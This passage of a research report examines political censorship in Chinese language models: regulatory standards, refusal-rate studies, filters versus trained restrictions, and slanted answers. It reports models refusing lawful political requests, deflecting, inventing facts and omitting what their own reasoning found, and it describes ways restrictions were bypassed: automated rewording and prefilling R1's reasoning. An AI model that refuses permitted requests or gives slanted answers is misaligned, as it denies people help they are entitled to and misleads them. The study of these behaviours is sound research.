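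According to the same text, the Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company that offered a chatbot only to foreigners would be exempt, as would a laboratory that used its model only for internal research.

Filing has become routine for Chinese AI companies. According to official statistics cited by Pan and Xu, 238 services completed filing in 2024. The total had reached 988 by the end of June 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and 1,245 by 31 October, according to the Cyberspace Administration's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). So 257 services completed filing in those four months, more than in all of 2024.

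An application that simply connects to a filed model follows a shorter procedure, registering with a local branch of the regulator. By the end of October, 955 applications had done so. Each must display the name and the filing or registration number of the model it uses. If the filed model refuses a question, the applications built on it will probably refuse it too, so one developer's decisions can affect the users of many products.

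### From a phrase in the law to a test question

The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, so companies don't have to follow it. But its stated purpose is to support filing, testing and evaluation, and a company that ignored it would have to convince the regulator in some other way. Forty-one organisations drafted the standard, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and companies that have to pass the assessment, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu.

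The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of core socialist values, has eight:

- incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- harm to national security, national interests or the national image
- separatism, or damage to national unity and social stability
- terrorism or extremism
- ethnic hatred
- violence, obscenity or pornography
- false and harmful information
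- other content that the law prohibits

None of the twelve values appears in this list by name. In practice, a developer upholds them by keeping eight kinds of content out of the model's answers. Most of the standard has little to do with party doctrine, since the other 23 risks concern discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, individual rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

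The ban on separatism shows how a general phrase becomes something a company can test.

| Where the requirement appears | What it involves for separatism |
|---|---|
| Interim Measures, Article 4 | A ban on inciting separatism or undermining national unity |
| The standard's list of risks | One of eight risks under core socialist values |
| Training data | Separatist content counts towards the 5% limit for each source |
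| Keyword library | At least 200 keywords, out of at least 10,000 in total |
| Questions for testing the model's content | At least 50, out of at least 2,000 |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 20, out of at least 500 |

The checks begin before the company collects any training data. It takes a random sample from each source, such as a website or a published data set. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy," a category that covers 29 of the 31 risks, the company may not use the source. For example, if it samples 1,000 pages of a Taiwanese news site and judges that 60 of them (6%) promote independence, it has to exclude the whole site, including its film reviews and weather reports. The company repeats the check on the data it has collected from each source, then filters all the remaining data. An assessor who reads 4,000 text samples from the filtered data should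 find at least 96% of them acceptable.

This rule probably increases the influence of the state media content that Waight and colleagues found in training data. Newspaper articles based on government scripts should pass the check easily, while many publications that contradict them would fail.

After training the model, the company tests its answers. It compiles a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it every month. An assessor asks the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of every risk. The standard applies this threshold to the model's original output, before other software has processed it, which gives companies a reason to train the model rather than rely on a filter alone.

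The company also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another of at least 500 that it must answer. The must-answer bank has to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, as well as subjects such as gender and health. To take invented examples, a request for a leaflet calling for Tibetan independence would belong in the must-refuse bank, and a question about how the National People's Congress works in the must-answer bank. The assessor tests the model on at least 300 questions from each bank. The model should refuse at least 95% of the must-refuse questions and no more than 5% of the must-answer questions.

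A developer therefore can't pass by having its model refuse every question about Chinese politics. The model has to discuss China's political system and history without harming the national image, and the safest way to do that is to repeat the official account. Specialised models can refuse more. The developer of a medical chatbot, for example, may leave Chinese history out of the must-answer bank, but should then put questions about it in the must-refuse bank.

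CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because its AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Companies also compile the question banks and write the criteria for judging answers, so a lenient company could pass a model that an official would fail.

### Campaigns and new rules

Officials also check the models directly. Pan and Xu cite a report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, that teams from the Cyberspace Administration audited Chinese models, paying particular attention to how they answered politically sensitive questions. From April to July 2025 the regulator also ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. It reported that during the campaign the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and two other companies improved the software that blocks politically sensitive and pornographic content.

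A larger campaign began in April 2026. Its first phase targeted models not filed with regulators, weak filtering, missing labels on AI-generated content and data poisoning (planting harmful or misleading material in training data). Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that the authorities took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed nine open-source data sets. DeepSeek added software that looks for anomalies in its training data. Zhipu built a content-review model that applies extra checks when a user's intentions change over several messages.

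The second phase dealt with fake news, vulgar or violent content, impersonation and harm to children. According to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), it led to the removal of 5.61 million items and action against 49,000 accounts. The published examples include invented disaster footage and AI versions of classic novels with lurid new plots, but none concerns a chatbot's answer to a political question.

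These examples may not be representative. Publicising a case about a forbidden political answer would draw attention to the answer, and if developers block such answers before launch, the regulator has little to punish afterwards. So it is hard to tell from the published cases how often companies get into trouble over their models' political answers.

China also added rules for AI companions, which simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) lists national security, the public interest and users' rights among their purposes. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes their content requirements, safety assessments and protections against addiction in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). In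 *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two other measures from the same period: rules on ethics reviews, in force since April, and a draft on digital humans.

Some Chinese scholars openly describe this kind of regulation as a way to put values into AI. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University compares a draft of the companion rules with laws in New York and California. Xin writes that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide what relationship they want with it, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach, in Xin's view, treats users as vulnerable and calls for designers to build social values into the product.

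### How nine models answered 145 questions

Pan and Xu tested whether models from China refuse political questions more often than models from elsewhere. They chose four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (three GPT models and two versions of Llama 2). Their 145 questions are all phrased like "Please tell me about the Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo." They took the subjects from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually.

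The researchers asked nearly every model each question 100 times, in separate conversations. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "sorry." This method agreed with human judgement more than 90% of the time.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time, with the highest rate coming from a version of Llama 2 whose makers had tried to remove its restrictions. Even excluding refusals, the Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter, and some were completely inaccurate.

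According to the study's supplement, BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, followed by questions about ethnic issues, such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans. It rarely refused questions about Chinese leaders and policies. The other Chinese models showed a similar pattern. Some refusals were harder to explain, such as DeepSeek declining to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu think this may be because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

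These differences could have causes other than regulation. Chinese models learn from text that censors have already shaped, and their developers may have different customers or fewer resources. Pan and Xu therefore ran several more comparisons. If training text were the main cause, the language of the question should matter a lot. Models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

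Pan and Xu also looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the Chinese famine of 1959–61 and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A model that refuses because it is weak or generally cautious should refuse these too. But the Chinese models refused them much less often than the sensitive ones, and the gap with the American models was much smaller. The result depends partly on Pan and Xu's judgement of what counts as sensitive, which they checked by searching for each subject on Baidu.

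The models' release dates are also consistent with regulation having an effect. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, is based on a version released before the Interim Measures took effect, and the other three came out afterwards. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins may also explain its lower refusal rate.

Pan and Xu caution that they observed the models at particular times and didn't vary the regulation, so they can't show that it caused the refusals. They also tested the models through the developers' programming interfaces, and the public apps may behave differently. In manual tests, they saw apps close or delete whole conversations. The study also can't show what the national standard has changed, because the tests took place in 2023 and 2025, and the newest Chinese model tested came out in January 2025, ten months before the standard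 took effect.

### The same request, set in China or elsewhere

Another weakness of comparing Chinese and American models is that the result can depend on which models the researchers choose. Liu and colleagues compared how often four Chinese and four American models refused political requests, such as help with manipulating an election, and equally harmful requests about subjects such as cybercrime. The gap in refusals between the Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But eight models can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and 17 of those divisions produced a difference at least as large. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

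In their main experiment, they therefore compared each model's answers to different versions of the same request. They wrote 216 political requests on 18 subjects, all from an ordinary citizen's point of view. For example, a request about a new minimum wage mentions Guangzhou and Wuhan in one version, Lyon and Marseille in another, and the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale in a third. Only the places and the word for the government differ between versions.

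Half the requests are for help organising other people for a lawful, peaceful action, such as a petition, boycott or strike. The other half are for help with research or writing that the user will do alone. In each half, the user supports the government's position in some requests and opposes it in others.

Liu and colleagues gave these requests to ten models in English. The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, and the American ones were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The other two were small open-weight models, one from each country. The table shows the percentage of requests that each group refused.

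| Type of request | Chinese models | American models | Small open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% | 36.8% |
| Set in another country | 24.0% | 0.0% | 22.2% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% | 22.2% |
| Organising others | 59.7% | 15.0% | 48.6% |
| Working alone | 32.6% | 0.5% | 5.6% |

Moving a request from another country to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 points. Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in Canada, but when the same petition was set in China, it declined to help and directed the user to official channels. Refusal rates were similar for real foreign cities and invented towns, which suggests that the models were responding to China in particular.

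The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse help with organising than with expressing an opinion, even when the user supported the government. They refused 23.6% of pro-government requests in which the user would work alone and 53.7% of those that involved organising others. For requests that opposed the government, the rates were 41.7% and 65.7%. A general reluctance to help with organising can't explain most of the difference, because organising raised the refusal rate by only 8 points for non-political events such as a charity book drive. King and his colleagues found a similar pattern on social media, where censors deleted posts about collective action whichever side they took.

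However, these rates combine requests about all three settings. The Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, half of which involved organising. Even if they refused every request to organise, they must also have refused at least 72% of the requests to research or write something alone. In English, then, they refused most political requests about China of either kind, and for these requests the distinction between organising and working alone can't have made nearly as much difference as the setting did.

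Such broad refusal goes well beyond the censorship that King and his colleagues observed, in which most criticism of government policies stayed online. To test whether the models simply couldn't tell criticism from organising, Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models to classify the requests without acting on them. Doubao refused some of these tasks, all about organising political action in China. The other three recognised that a critical request involved no organising 95.2% of the time. The models can therefore make the distinction, but often don't act on it.

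That leaves several possible explanations. Developers may restrict the models too much because of the one-sided penalty described in the previous section. Safety training on other dangerous subjects may have led the models to avoid politics, or they may have learned the pattern from their training text. The experiment can't distinguish between them.

A model can become cautious about Chinese politics without having to satisfy a Chinese regulator, as the American results show and the Oversight Board's test also suggested. The American models refused 22.9% of requests about China but almost none about other countries. The user's side affected their refusals only in requests to organise others, which raised the refusal rate by about 7 points when the user supported the government and about 22 points when the user opposed it. Chinese regulation may therefore not explain all of the Chinese models'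 caution, although they reacted nearly three times as strongly as the American models to a Chinese setting.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Chinese models in Chinese, organising had almost the same effect as in English, an increase of about 29 points. But the gap in refusals between requests about China and those about other countries shrank from 62 points to about 20. The models evaded 23% of political requests without openly refusing, for example by referring the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting these evasions as refusals widened the gap, but it was still smaller than in English. Someone who tested the models only in English would therefore overestimate how often users in China get an outright refusal, and could easily miss the evasive answers they get instead.

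In a separate test, an automated program reworded each refused request up to 64 times. The Chinese models eventually complied with 74.5% of the requests they had first refused in English. Liu and colleagues call these results preliminary and don't treat them as an estimate of what real users would achieve. As with the Great Firewall, even a weak restriction may stop most people.

Two AI models classified the answers as refusals or not. Their decisions closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480 answers, but a full human check is still under way. The study covers only the versions available in 2026, and later ones may behave differently. Liu and colleagues counted requests blocked by a provider's content filter as refusals, so their figures don't show how much of the restriction is in the models' weights.

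## Values in the model's weights versus filters on its output

A chatbot may refuse to discuss a subject because of how the model was trained or because a filter blocked its answer. The refusal rates in the previous section mostly don't show which. A provider can use either method or both, and the choice affects how fast it can change the rule, what users notice and whether the rule applies to downloaded copies of the model.

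### How the two methods work

To build a filter, a provider compiles a list of forbidden words and usually trains a classifier, a small model that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable. To put the same rule in the weights, the developer fine-tunes the model on questions about the subject, paired with the desired answers. The developer then has to test whether the model follows the rule on new questions and whether its other abilities have suffered.

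| | Filter | Training |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider builds | A keyword list and a classifier | Example answers or ratings, and test questions |
| Adding a forbidden subject | Add words to the list | Train and test the model again |
| What the user sees | An error, a stock refusal or an answer that disappears | A refusal written by the model, or a fluent official account |
| Typical failures | Blocks harmless text with a listed word; misses forbidden ideas in other words | Spreads to related subjects; fails when the user changes the form of the request |
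| Downloaded copies | The rule stays behind | The rule comes along until somebody retrains the model |

Suppose Norland's police arrest a union leader one morning and the ministry bans all mention of her. A provider with a filter can add her name to it by noon. The filter will also catch answers the model draws from that day's news, which its training couldn't have covered. Retraining the model might cost only a few dollars in computing, but testing the new version takes longer than updating the filter.

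Filters are fast but crude. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes a test of AI models on questions about companies' annual reports. The programming interface run by Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.6, rejected 20 of the questions as "high risk". Eight concerned the distiller Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Two concerned the fashion company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions business disruptions from protests in Hong Kong. Six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive.

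### The Chinese standard asks for both

The Chinese national standard applies its 90% pass rate, described in the previous section, to unfiltered answers, so a filter can't help a model pass. Under the standard, a company that later finds a problem through monitoring is to correct the model itself, using methods such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The standard also calls for filters. In CSET's translation, providers have to check users' messages with keywords, classifiers or other means, and set rules for suspending users who repeatedly enter forbidden content. They should update the keyword library at least once a week, compared with once a month for the test questions. After an important change to the model, they have to repeat their internal safety assessment, which makes retraining slower than editing a list. A model that runs on a phone or other device needs a keyword filter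 there too, updated whenever the device goes online, but someone who downloads only the weights doesn't get that filter.

An invented example shows what the combination achieves. Suppose a model just passes, so that 10% of its test answers break a rule, and a filter catches 95% of those. The share that reaches users is

0.10 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.005, or 0.5%

Without the filter, the model would need a 99.5% pass rate to do as well. But the unwanted answers a model still gives after training may be the indirectly worded ones, which a filter also tends to miss. If the filter caught only 60% of them, 4% of all answers would be unwanted and still reach users.

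In everyday use, the filter's mistakes about harmless text matter more. Suppose 1,000 out of a million ordinary answers break a rule, and the filter catches 95% of them but also blocks 1% of the acceptable ones. It then blocks 950 forbidden answers and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than 90% of what it blocks is harmless. Loosening the filter would let through more forbidden answers, which are the ones that carry a penalty.

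### Answers that disappear

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still generating it, so an output filter may not detect a forbidden subject until the user has read several sentences. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), filters on the servers behind DeepSeek's official app interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

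*Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, describes the same behaviour on Kimi's international website. When the researchers asked Kimi-K2-Thinking about Xinjiang or China's international reputation, it began to draw on foreign sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. They link this to an algorithm that screens for "illegal and harmful information", which Moonshot filed with the Chinese regulator in March 2024.

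An interruption can also stop an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) records a case in which an agent was summarising research on DeepSeek's censorship when its reply broke off mid-sentence. It was followed by a line in Chinese suggesting a change of subject, then an unknown-error message. A filter would explain the interruption, though the message doesn't give the cause.

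Deleting an answer after part of it has appeared is a poor way to hide information, because the user has seen that part and can tell which subject triggered the filter. The provider could avoid this by withholding each answer until the filter has checked all of it, but then every user would wait longer, even for harmless requests such as recipes.

### Comparing the official service with the weights

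Researchers locate a restriction by putting the same questions to the official service and to the open weights run on computers they control. If only the official service refuses, the cause is probably outside the weights. If both refuse, the weights contain a restriction, though the service may also have a filter.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1 in *R1dacted*, the most detailed study of this kind. They used an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet to identify 96 sensitive subjects, then gathered questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, to exclude those that most models refuse for non-political reasons, such as how to make a bomb. From the rest, they kept about 10,030 to which R1 gave a censored answer.

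R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step on these questions. In 97.3% of cases it gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the other 2.7% it openly refused. The published weights behave this way even when run outside DeepSeek's app, so the app's filters can't be the cause.

Naseh and colleagues had selected the questions because R1 censored them, so the total doesn't show how often R1 censors questions. They therefore wrote 30 new questions on each of the 96 subjects. R1 censored all 30 on 66 subjects. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward.

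However, R1 summarised and translated articles on the same subjects without any sign of censorship. It also answered nearly 98% of the 10,030 questions when the researchers began its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them where necessary. R1 had apparently learned to respond to direct questions in a particular way, but still had much of the information.

Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B has the opposite arrangement. When Naseh and colleagues ran the downloaded weights, the model clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions. The official web version was much stricter, though they give no figure. Alibaba's newer open-weight model Qwen3-8B has more of the restriction in its weights. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that the model censored 74% of a set of test questions, and that several Qwen models accessed through an online interface returned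 too many errors to test, which suggests an additional filter.

Some services combine the two methods. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Moonshot's interface blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before they reached its Kimi K3 model. Across all 200, Kimi K3 complied 64 percentage points less often than it did with harmless prompts. Blocking can explain at most 27.5 points of that gap, so most of it probably comes from the model.

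When researchers have access only to the official service, the form of a failed answer can also help them tell a filter from training. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek's official interface to comment on 646 subjects that Chinese censors had targeted. For 12 of them, it returned an error or nothing, which suggests a filter. For another 72, R1's reasoning discussed the subject but its answer contained none of the keywords. That looks more like training, although DeepSeek hasn't said whether other software intervenes between the reasoning and the answer.

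Comparing models' internal activations gives more direct evidence. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training the pre-trained version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the post-trained version's activations on harmless text. The two versions then matched on other subjects but still differed sharply on sensitive questions about China. The same procedure with Llama 2 produced no such gap. Qwen's post-training had therefore changed how the model processes these subjects, though the experiment can't show what Qwen's developers intended.

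### What can mislead the comparison

The way a request reaches a model can change the result. When the researchers in the annual-report study sent the 20 rejected questions through another company's service, Kimi K2.6 answered all of them, even though that company passed them to Moonshot's own systems. A test through an intermediary can therefore miss a filter that direct customers encounter. Using an intermediary can also add restrictions. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), the companies hosting models for the intermediary OpenRouter may use their own system prompts or altered versions of a model.

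The official service may also have features that the weights alone lack. Colville and colleagues found that Kimi's website gave more balanced answers about religious freedom and Uyghur cultural exchanges than the downloadable version did. They think this is because the website can search the internet, while the downloadable version has only what the model learned in training. So bypassing the official service and its filter doesn't always lead to freer answers.

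Censorship can also vary with the language of the prompt. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. But Colville and colleagues found that the downloadable version often repeated official positions in English. The two tests used different questions and may have counted different things as censorship.

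### What distilled models inherit

Developers often make small models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into six smaller Qwen and Llama models. Naseh and colleagues gave these models the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, and the models censored only between 0.15% and 0.30% of them, probably because few of the 800,000 examples dealt with forbidden subjects.

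Naseh and colleagues tested the effect of such examples by adding some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning exercises and training a small Qwen model on the mixture. With 30 added answers, the model censored 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it censored 82%, and with ten copies of a single refusal, it censored 98.5%. Its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell, but it also censored more questions on other Chinese subjects and more often skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions.

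Other tests suggest that DeepSeek's distilled models inherited more censorship than Naseh's figures imply. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) reports that distilled Qwen models refused politically sensitive prompts more often than harmful ones. Its prompts appear to come from a collection that Naseh and colleagues had rejected because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of them. That could explain many of the refusals, but not why the distilled models skipped their reasoning on at least 60% of these prompts and rarely did so on others. R1 also skips its reasoning when it censors.

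A small test by Fortune (2025) also found that a distilled model inherited only some of the original model's restrictions. The distilled model, running on a laptop, answered questions about the Tiananmen massacre and the suppression of the Uyghurs. It refused to say whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad, but answered the same question about Donald Trump. CrowdStrike's programming tests, described earlier, found some of R1's biases in a distilled Llama model.

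*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a newer experiment in which a distilled model did not inherit the original's censorship. The American company CTGT distilled the model from DeepSeek V4 Flash, mainly for financial reasoning. When the models were asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model responded that there was no evidence of them, while the distilled one described "internment-type facilities". CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts, but it tested only one combination of models and didn't establish why the censorship failed to carry over. The result fits Naseh's experiment if CTGT's training examples contained little about Chinese politics.

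### Products built on Chinese weights

Fine-tuning downloaded weights starts with everything the original developer put in them, whereas distillation transfers only what appears in the answers used for training. Restrictions should therefore survive more often in fine-tuned products than in distilled ones. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including Chinese originals and models built on them elsewhere, and found none completely free of official Chinese framing.

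Abeja, a Japanese company that has received government grants to develop AI, built its model on Qwen2.5. When researchers asked the model in Japanese about human rights violations in Xinjiang, it answered in Chinese. It listed the allegations along with the Chinese government's denials, and in one answer wrote that it was inclined to support the government's official position. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslims, is built on DeepSeek-V3. It gave a balanced answer about "the history of Taiwan as its own country", but when the researchers misspelled "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China.

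These individual cases come from a qualitative study that usually put each question to a model three times, so they show that restrictions can survive but not how often. But many developers could be affected. According to Colville and colleagues, 39% of the fine-tuned models created on the sharing site Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were based on Qwen models. The licences often don't require a company to name the original model, so its customers may not know where their chatbot's account of Xinjiang comes from.

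Removing the restrictions takes money and some knowledge of Chinese politics. Colville and colleagues argue that European law also discourages it, because a company that substantially retrains a model takes on heavier legal duties than one that offers it largely unchanged.

Many products have little to do with politics. Albergotti reports that Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, drew criticism in March 2026 for building its Composer 2 model on Kimi 2.5. Programmers rarely ask such a tool about Taiwan, so their concern is whether political training affects the code it writes. CrowdStrike's results are the main evidence on this, and they are still uncertain.

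### Why a government might prefer one or the other

A government that mainly wants to control news at home has good reasons to choose filters. It can block a name within hours and unblock it just as quickly. A filter also identifies users who keep asking about forbidden subjects. And if foreign customers would object to the filter, the developer can sell them the same model without it.

A filter can only block an answer or replace it with prepared text. A government that wants the model to argue its case has to put that case in the weights or the system prompt. A rule in the weights also comes with every downloaded copy, and it doesn't produce the error messages and disappearing answers that reveal a filter. The drawback is that the official line may change. If Norland's next government honoured the dockworkers of Vell as heroes, copies downloaded earlier would still call them agitators.

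A filter also leaves the model's preferences unchanged. If the ministry put a filter on a model that favours a free press, the model would still choose "Newspapers may publish without a licence" in a forced-choice test, and the filter would hide the answer. For a chatbot, this may be enough for the ministry, since users see only the filtered text.

A word filter is less adequate for agents. Suppose a Norlandic company has an agent rank 50 job applicants, one of whom helped organise the strike at Vell. The agent produces only a list of names and scores, which contains no words for the filter to block. If the ministry has relied on a filter, the agent may rank the organiser first, whereas a model trained to distrust strikers may move him down the list without writing anything that reveals why. A filtered agent could also book a hall for a memorial to the dead without using a forbidden word.

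A provider could also filter actions, such as payments to banned groups, but it would have to anticipate each kind of action the government might object to. Training could cover cases that nobody listed, because its effects spread beyond the training examples. As companies hand more decisions to agents, a government that wants to control those decisions will have more reason to demand changes to the weights. Such changes might not reliably alter what agents do, since measured preferences have so far been a poor guide to how models carry out tasks.

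## From refusing to answer to slanted answers

A developer can build a government's position into a model's weights by training the model to refuse certain questions or to answer them in the government's favour. Users can tell that a model is withholding something when it refuses, but they have no obvious reason to check a slanted answer. If a model wrongly describes an old news photograph as a military parade, only people who already know the photograph would notice the error, and they would have little reason to ask about it.

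### Five forms of slant

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu classed an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key parts of a correct answer. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. The rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, so by this measure they did no worse than the American models.

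Pan and Xu sort these answers into three patterns: the model disputes the question (refutation), omits the main point (avoidance), or makes something up (fabrication). In an example of refutation, they asked one Chinese model about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, and it replied that no official information in China described him as an activist, adding that China is "a country ruled by law".

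*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later study of models that describe pictures, uses three other categories: substitution, endorsement and deflection. Combining the two schemes gives five forms of slanted answer. The examples of substitution, endorsement and deflection in this table all come from one answer, in which Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B described a photograph of detainees in Xinjiang.

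| Form | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out | Omits the central fact | A description of China's internet policy that praises lawful management and never mentions the Great Firewall |
| Substituting | Replaces a sensitive description with a harmless one | The detention camp becomes a "vocational skills education and training centre" |
| Endorsing | Adds the government's judgement | The centres protect "citizen safety and social harmony" and have local support |
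| Deflecting | Shifts attention or blame elsewhere | Foreign forces created the "misunderstanding" that these are re-education camps |
| Inventing | Makes up facts | Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, was a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology |

Refutation doesn't fit neatly into the table, because the model both declines to answer and promotes the official position. Yang and colleagues found a similar mixture when they showed Qwen3-VL-8B a photograph of the protest banners that Peng Lifa hung from a Beijing bridge in 2022. The model refused to describe the picture, called the banners illegal political propaganda, and told the user to report such material to the authorities.

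A single search would expose the invented biography of Liu Xiaobo, but an omission is harder to catch because it leaves the reader no false statement to check. Invention is also the weakest evidence of political training, since language models often make mistakes about people who are rarely mentioned in their training data. The American models also gave inaccurate answers, so some inaccuracy has nothing to do with Chinese regulation.

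### What DeepSeek-R1 dropped from its own reasoning

To show that a model left something out, a researcher needs some idea of what it could have written. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning can provide this, because the model normally writes it out before answering. In early 2025, Qiu and colleagues compared R1's reasoning with its answers, using its Chinese-language comments on the 646 censored subjects mentioned in the previous section.

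In the 72 cases already described, about 11% of the total, the answer contained none of the keywords from the reasoning. This never happened with 20 comparison subjects, such as global warming and the US Capitol riot. R1 changed the subject more often when asked about a particular event than about a general issue. Most of these cases involved criticism of the Chinese leadership or calls for collective action.

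For the remaining answers, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated its reply as the answer that the reasoning should have led to. They then compared the words in the two answers. For questions about events, there were 68 times when "policy" appeared in V3's answer but not in R1's, 58 for "fact" and 52 for "transparency". R1 also used "media", "oversight" and "participation" less often than V3 did. On general issues, R1 used "innovation" and "enhance" more often, and the researchers note that both are among the 500 most frequent words in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

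The 72 answers without keywords are better evidence than these word lists. V3 is a different model with its own style, which may be why "dimension" and "core" were also among the words most often missing from R1's answers. A word can also be missing because R1 used a synonym, and the most frequent words in any newspaper include many ordinary ones. V3 comes from the same developer as R1, so comparing the two can't reveal anything that both leave out.

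The reasoning may be slanted too. On historical subjects, R1's answers closely matched those V3 wrote from R1's reasoning, although R1 had censored about a quarter of these subjects. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning may have strayed from the question along with the answer. In such a case, checking the model's reasoning for omissions would reveal nothing.

### Nine models and 200 photographs

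Yang and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, on nine open-weight models that accept pictures as well as text. Seven are Chinese: four generations of Alibaba's Qwen, plus GLM-4.6V-Flash, InternVL3 and MiniCPM-V. The other two are Pixtral, from the French company Mistral, and a version of Meta's Llama 3.2. The researchers collected 200 photographs on sensitive subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan, and listed the facts that a faithful description of each photograph should include.

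In the main test, they asked each model to describe every photograph three times in Chinese and three times in English. For 52 of the subjects, they also compared what a model wrote when shown the picture with what it wrote when given only the subject's name. They also altered 14 images, for example by reducing them to silhouettes. The whole study produced 21,708 answers.

Two AI models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, judged every answer. They recorded refusals and state-aligned framing separately, so an answer could count as either, both or neither. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from Opus, which the researchers chose in advance as their main judge.

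The judge found state-aligned framing in 10.9% of all answers and refusals in 4.1%. Framing appeared in 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of answers to English ones. After accounting for the type of task and the model's origin, Yang and colleagues estimate that the odds of state-aligned framing (the number of slanted answers divided by the number of other answers) were 3.67 times as high for Chinese prompts as for English ones. But refusals were slightly less common in Chinese.

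All nine models gave slanted answers more often in Chinese, including the two Western ones, whose combined rate rose from 1.6% to 6.4%. Mistral and Meta were not required to uphold core socialist values, so their models' training text is a more likely cause, as in the experiments on state media described earlier.

The difference between Chinese and Western models is less certain. Opus found framing in 12.9% of the Chinese models' answers and 4.0% of the Western models', while GPT-5.5 found it in 14.4% and 8.9%. With only two Western models, a test that counts each model as one observation can't establish the difference. In Opus's ratings, however, the gap was about 12 percentage points on the most sensitive photographs and only 3 on the milder ones, such as an official portrait of Mao. A general difference in model quality would not obviously produce that pattern.

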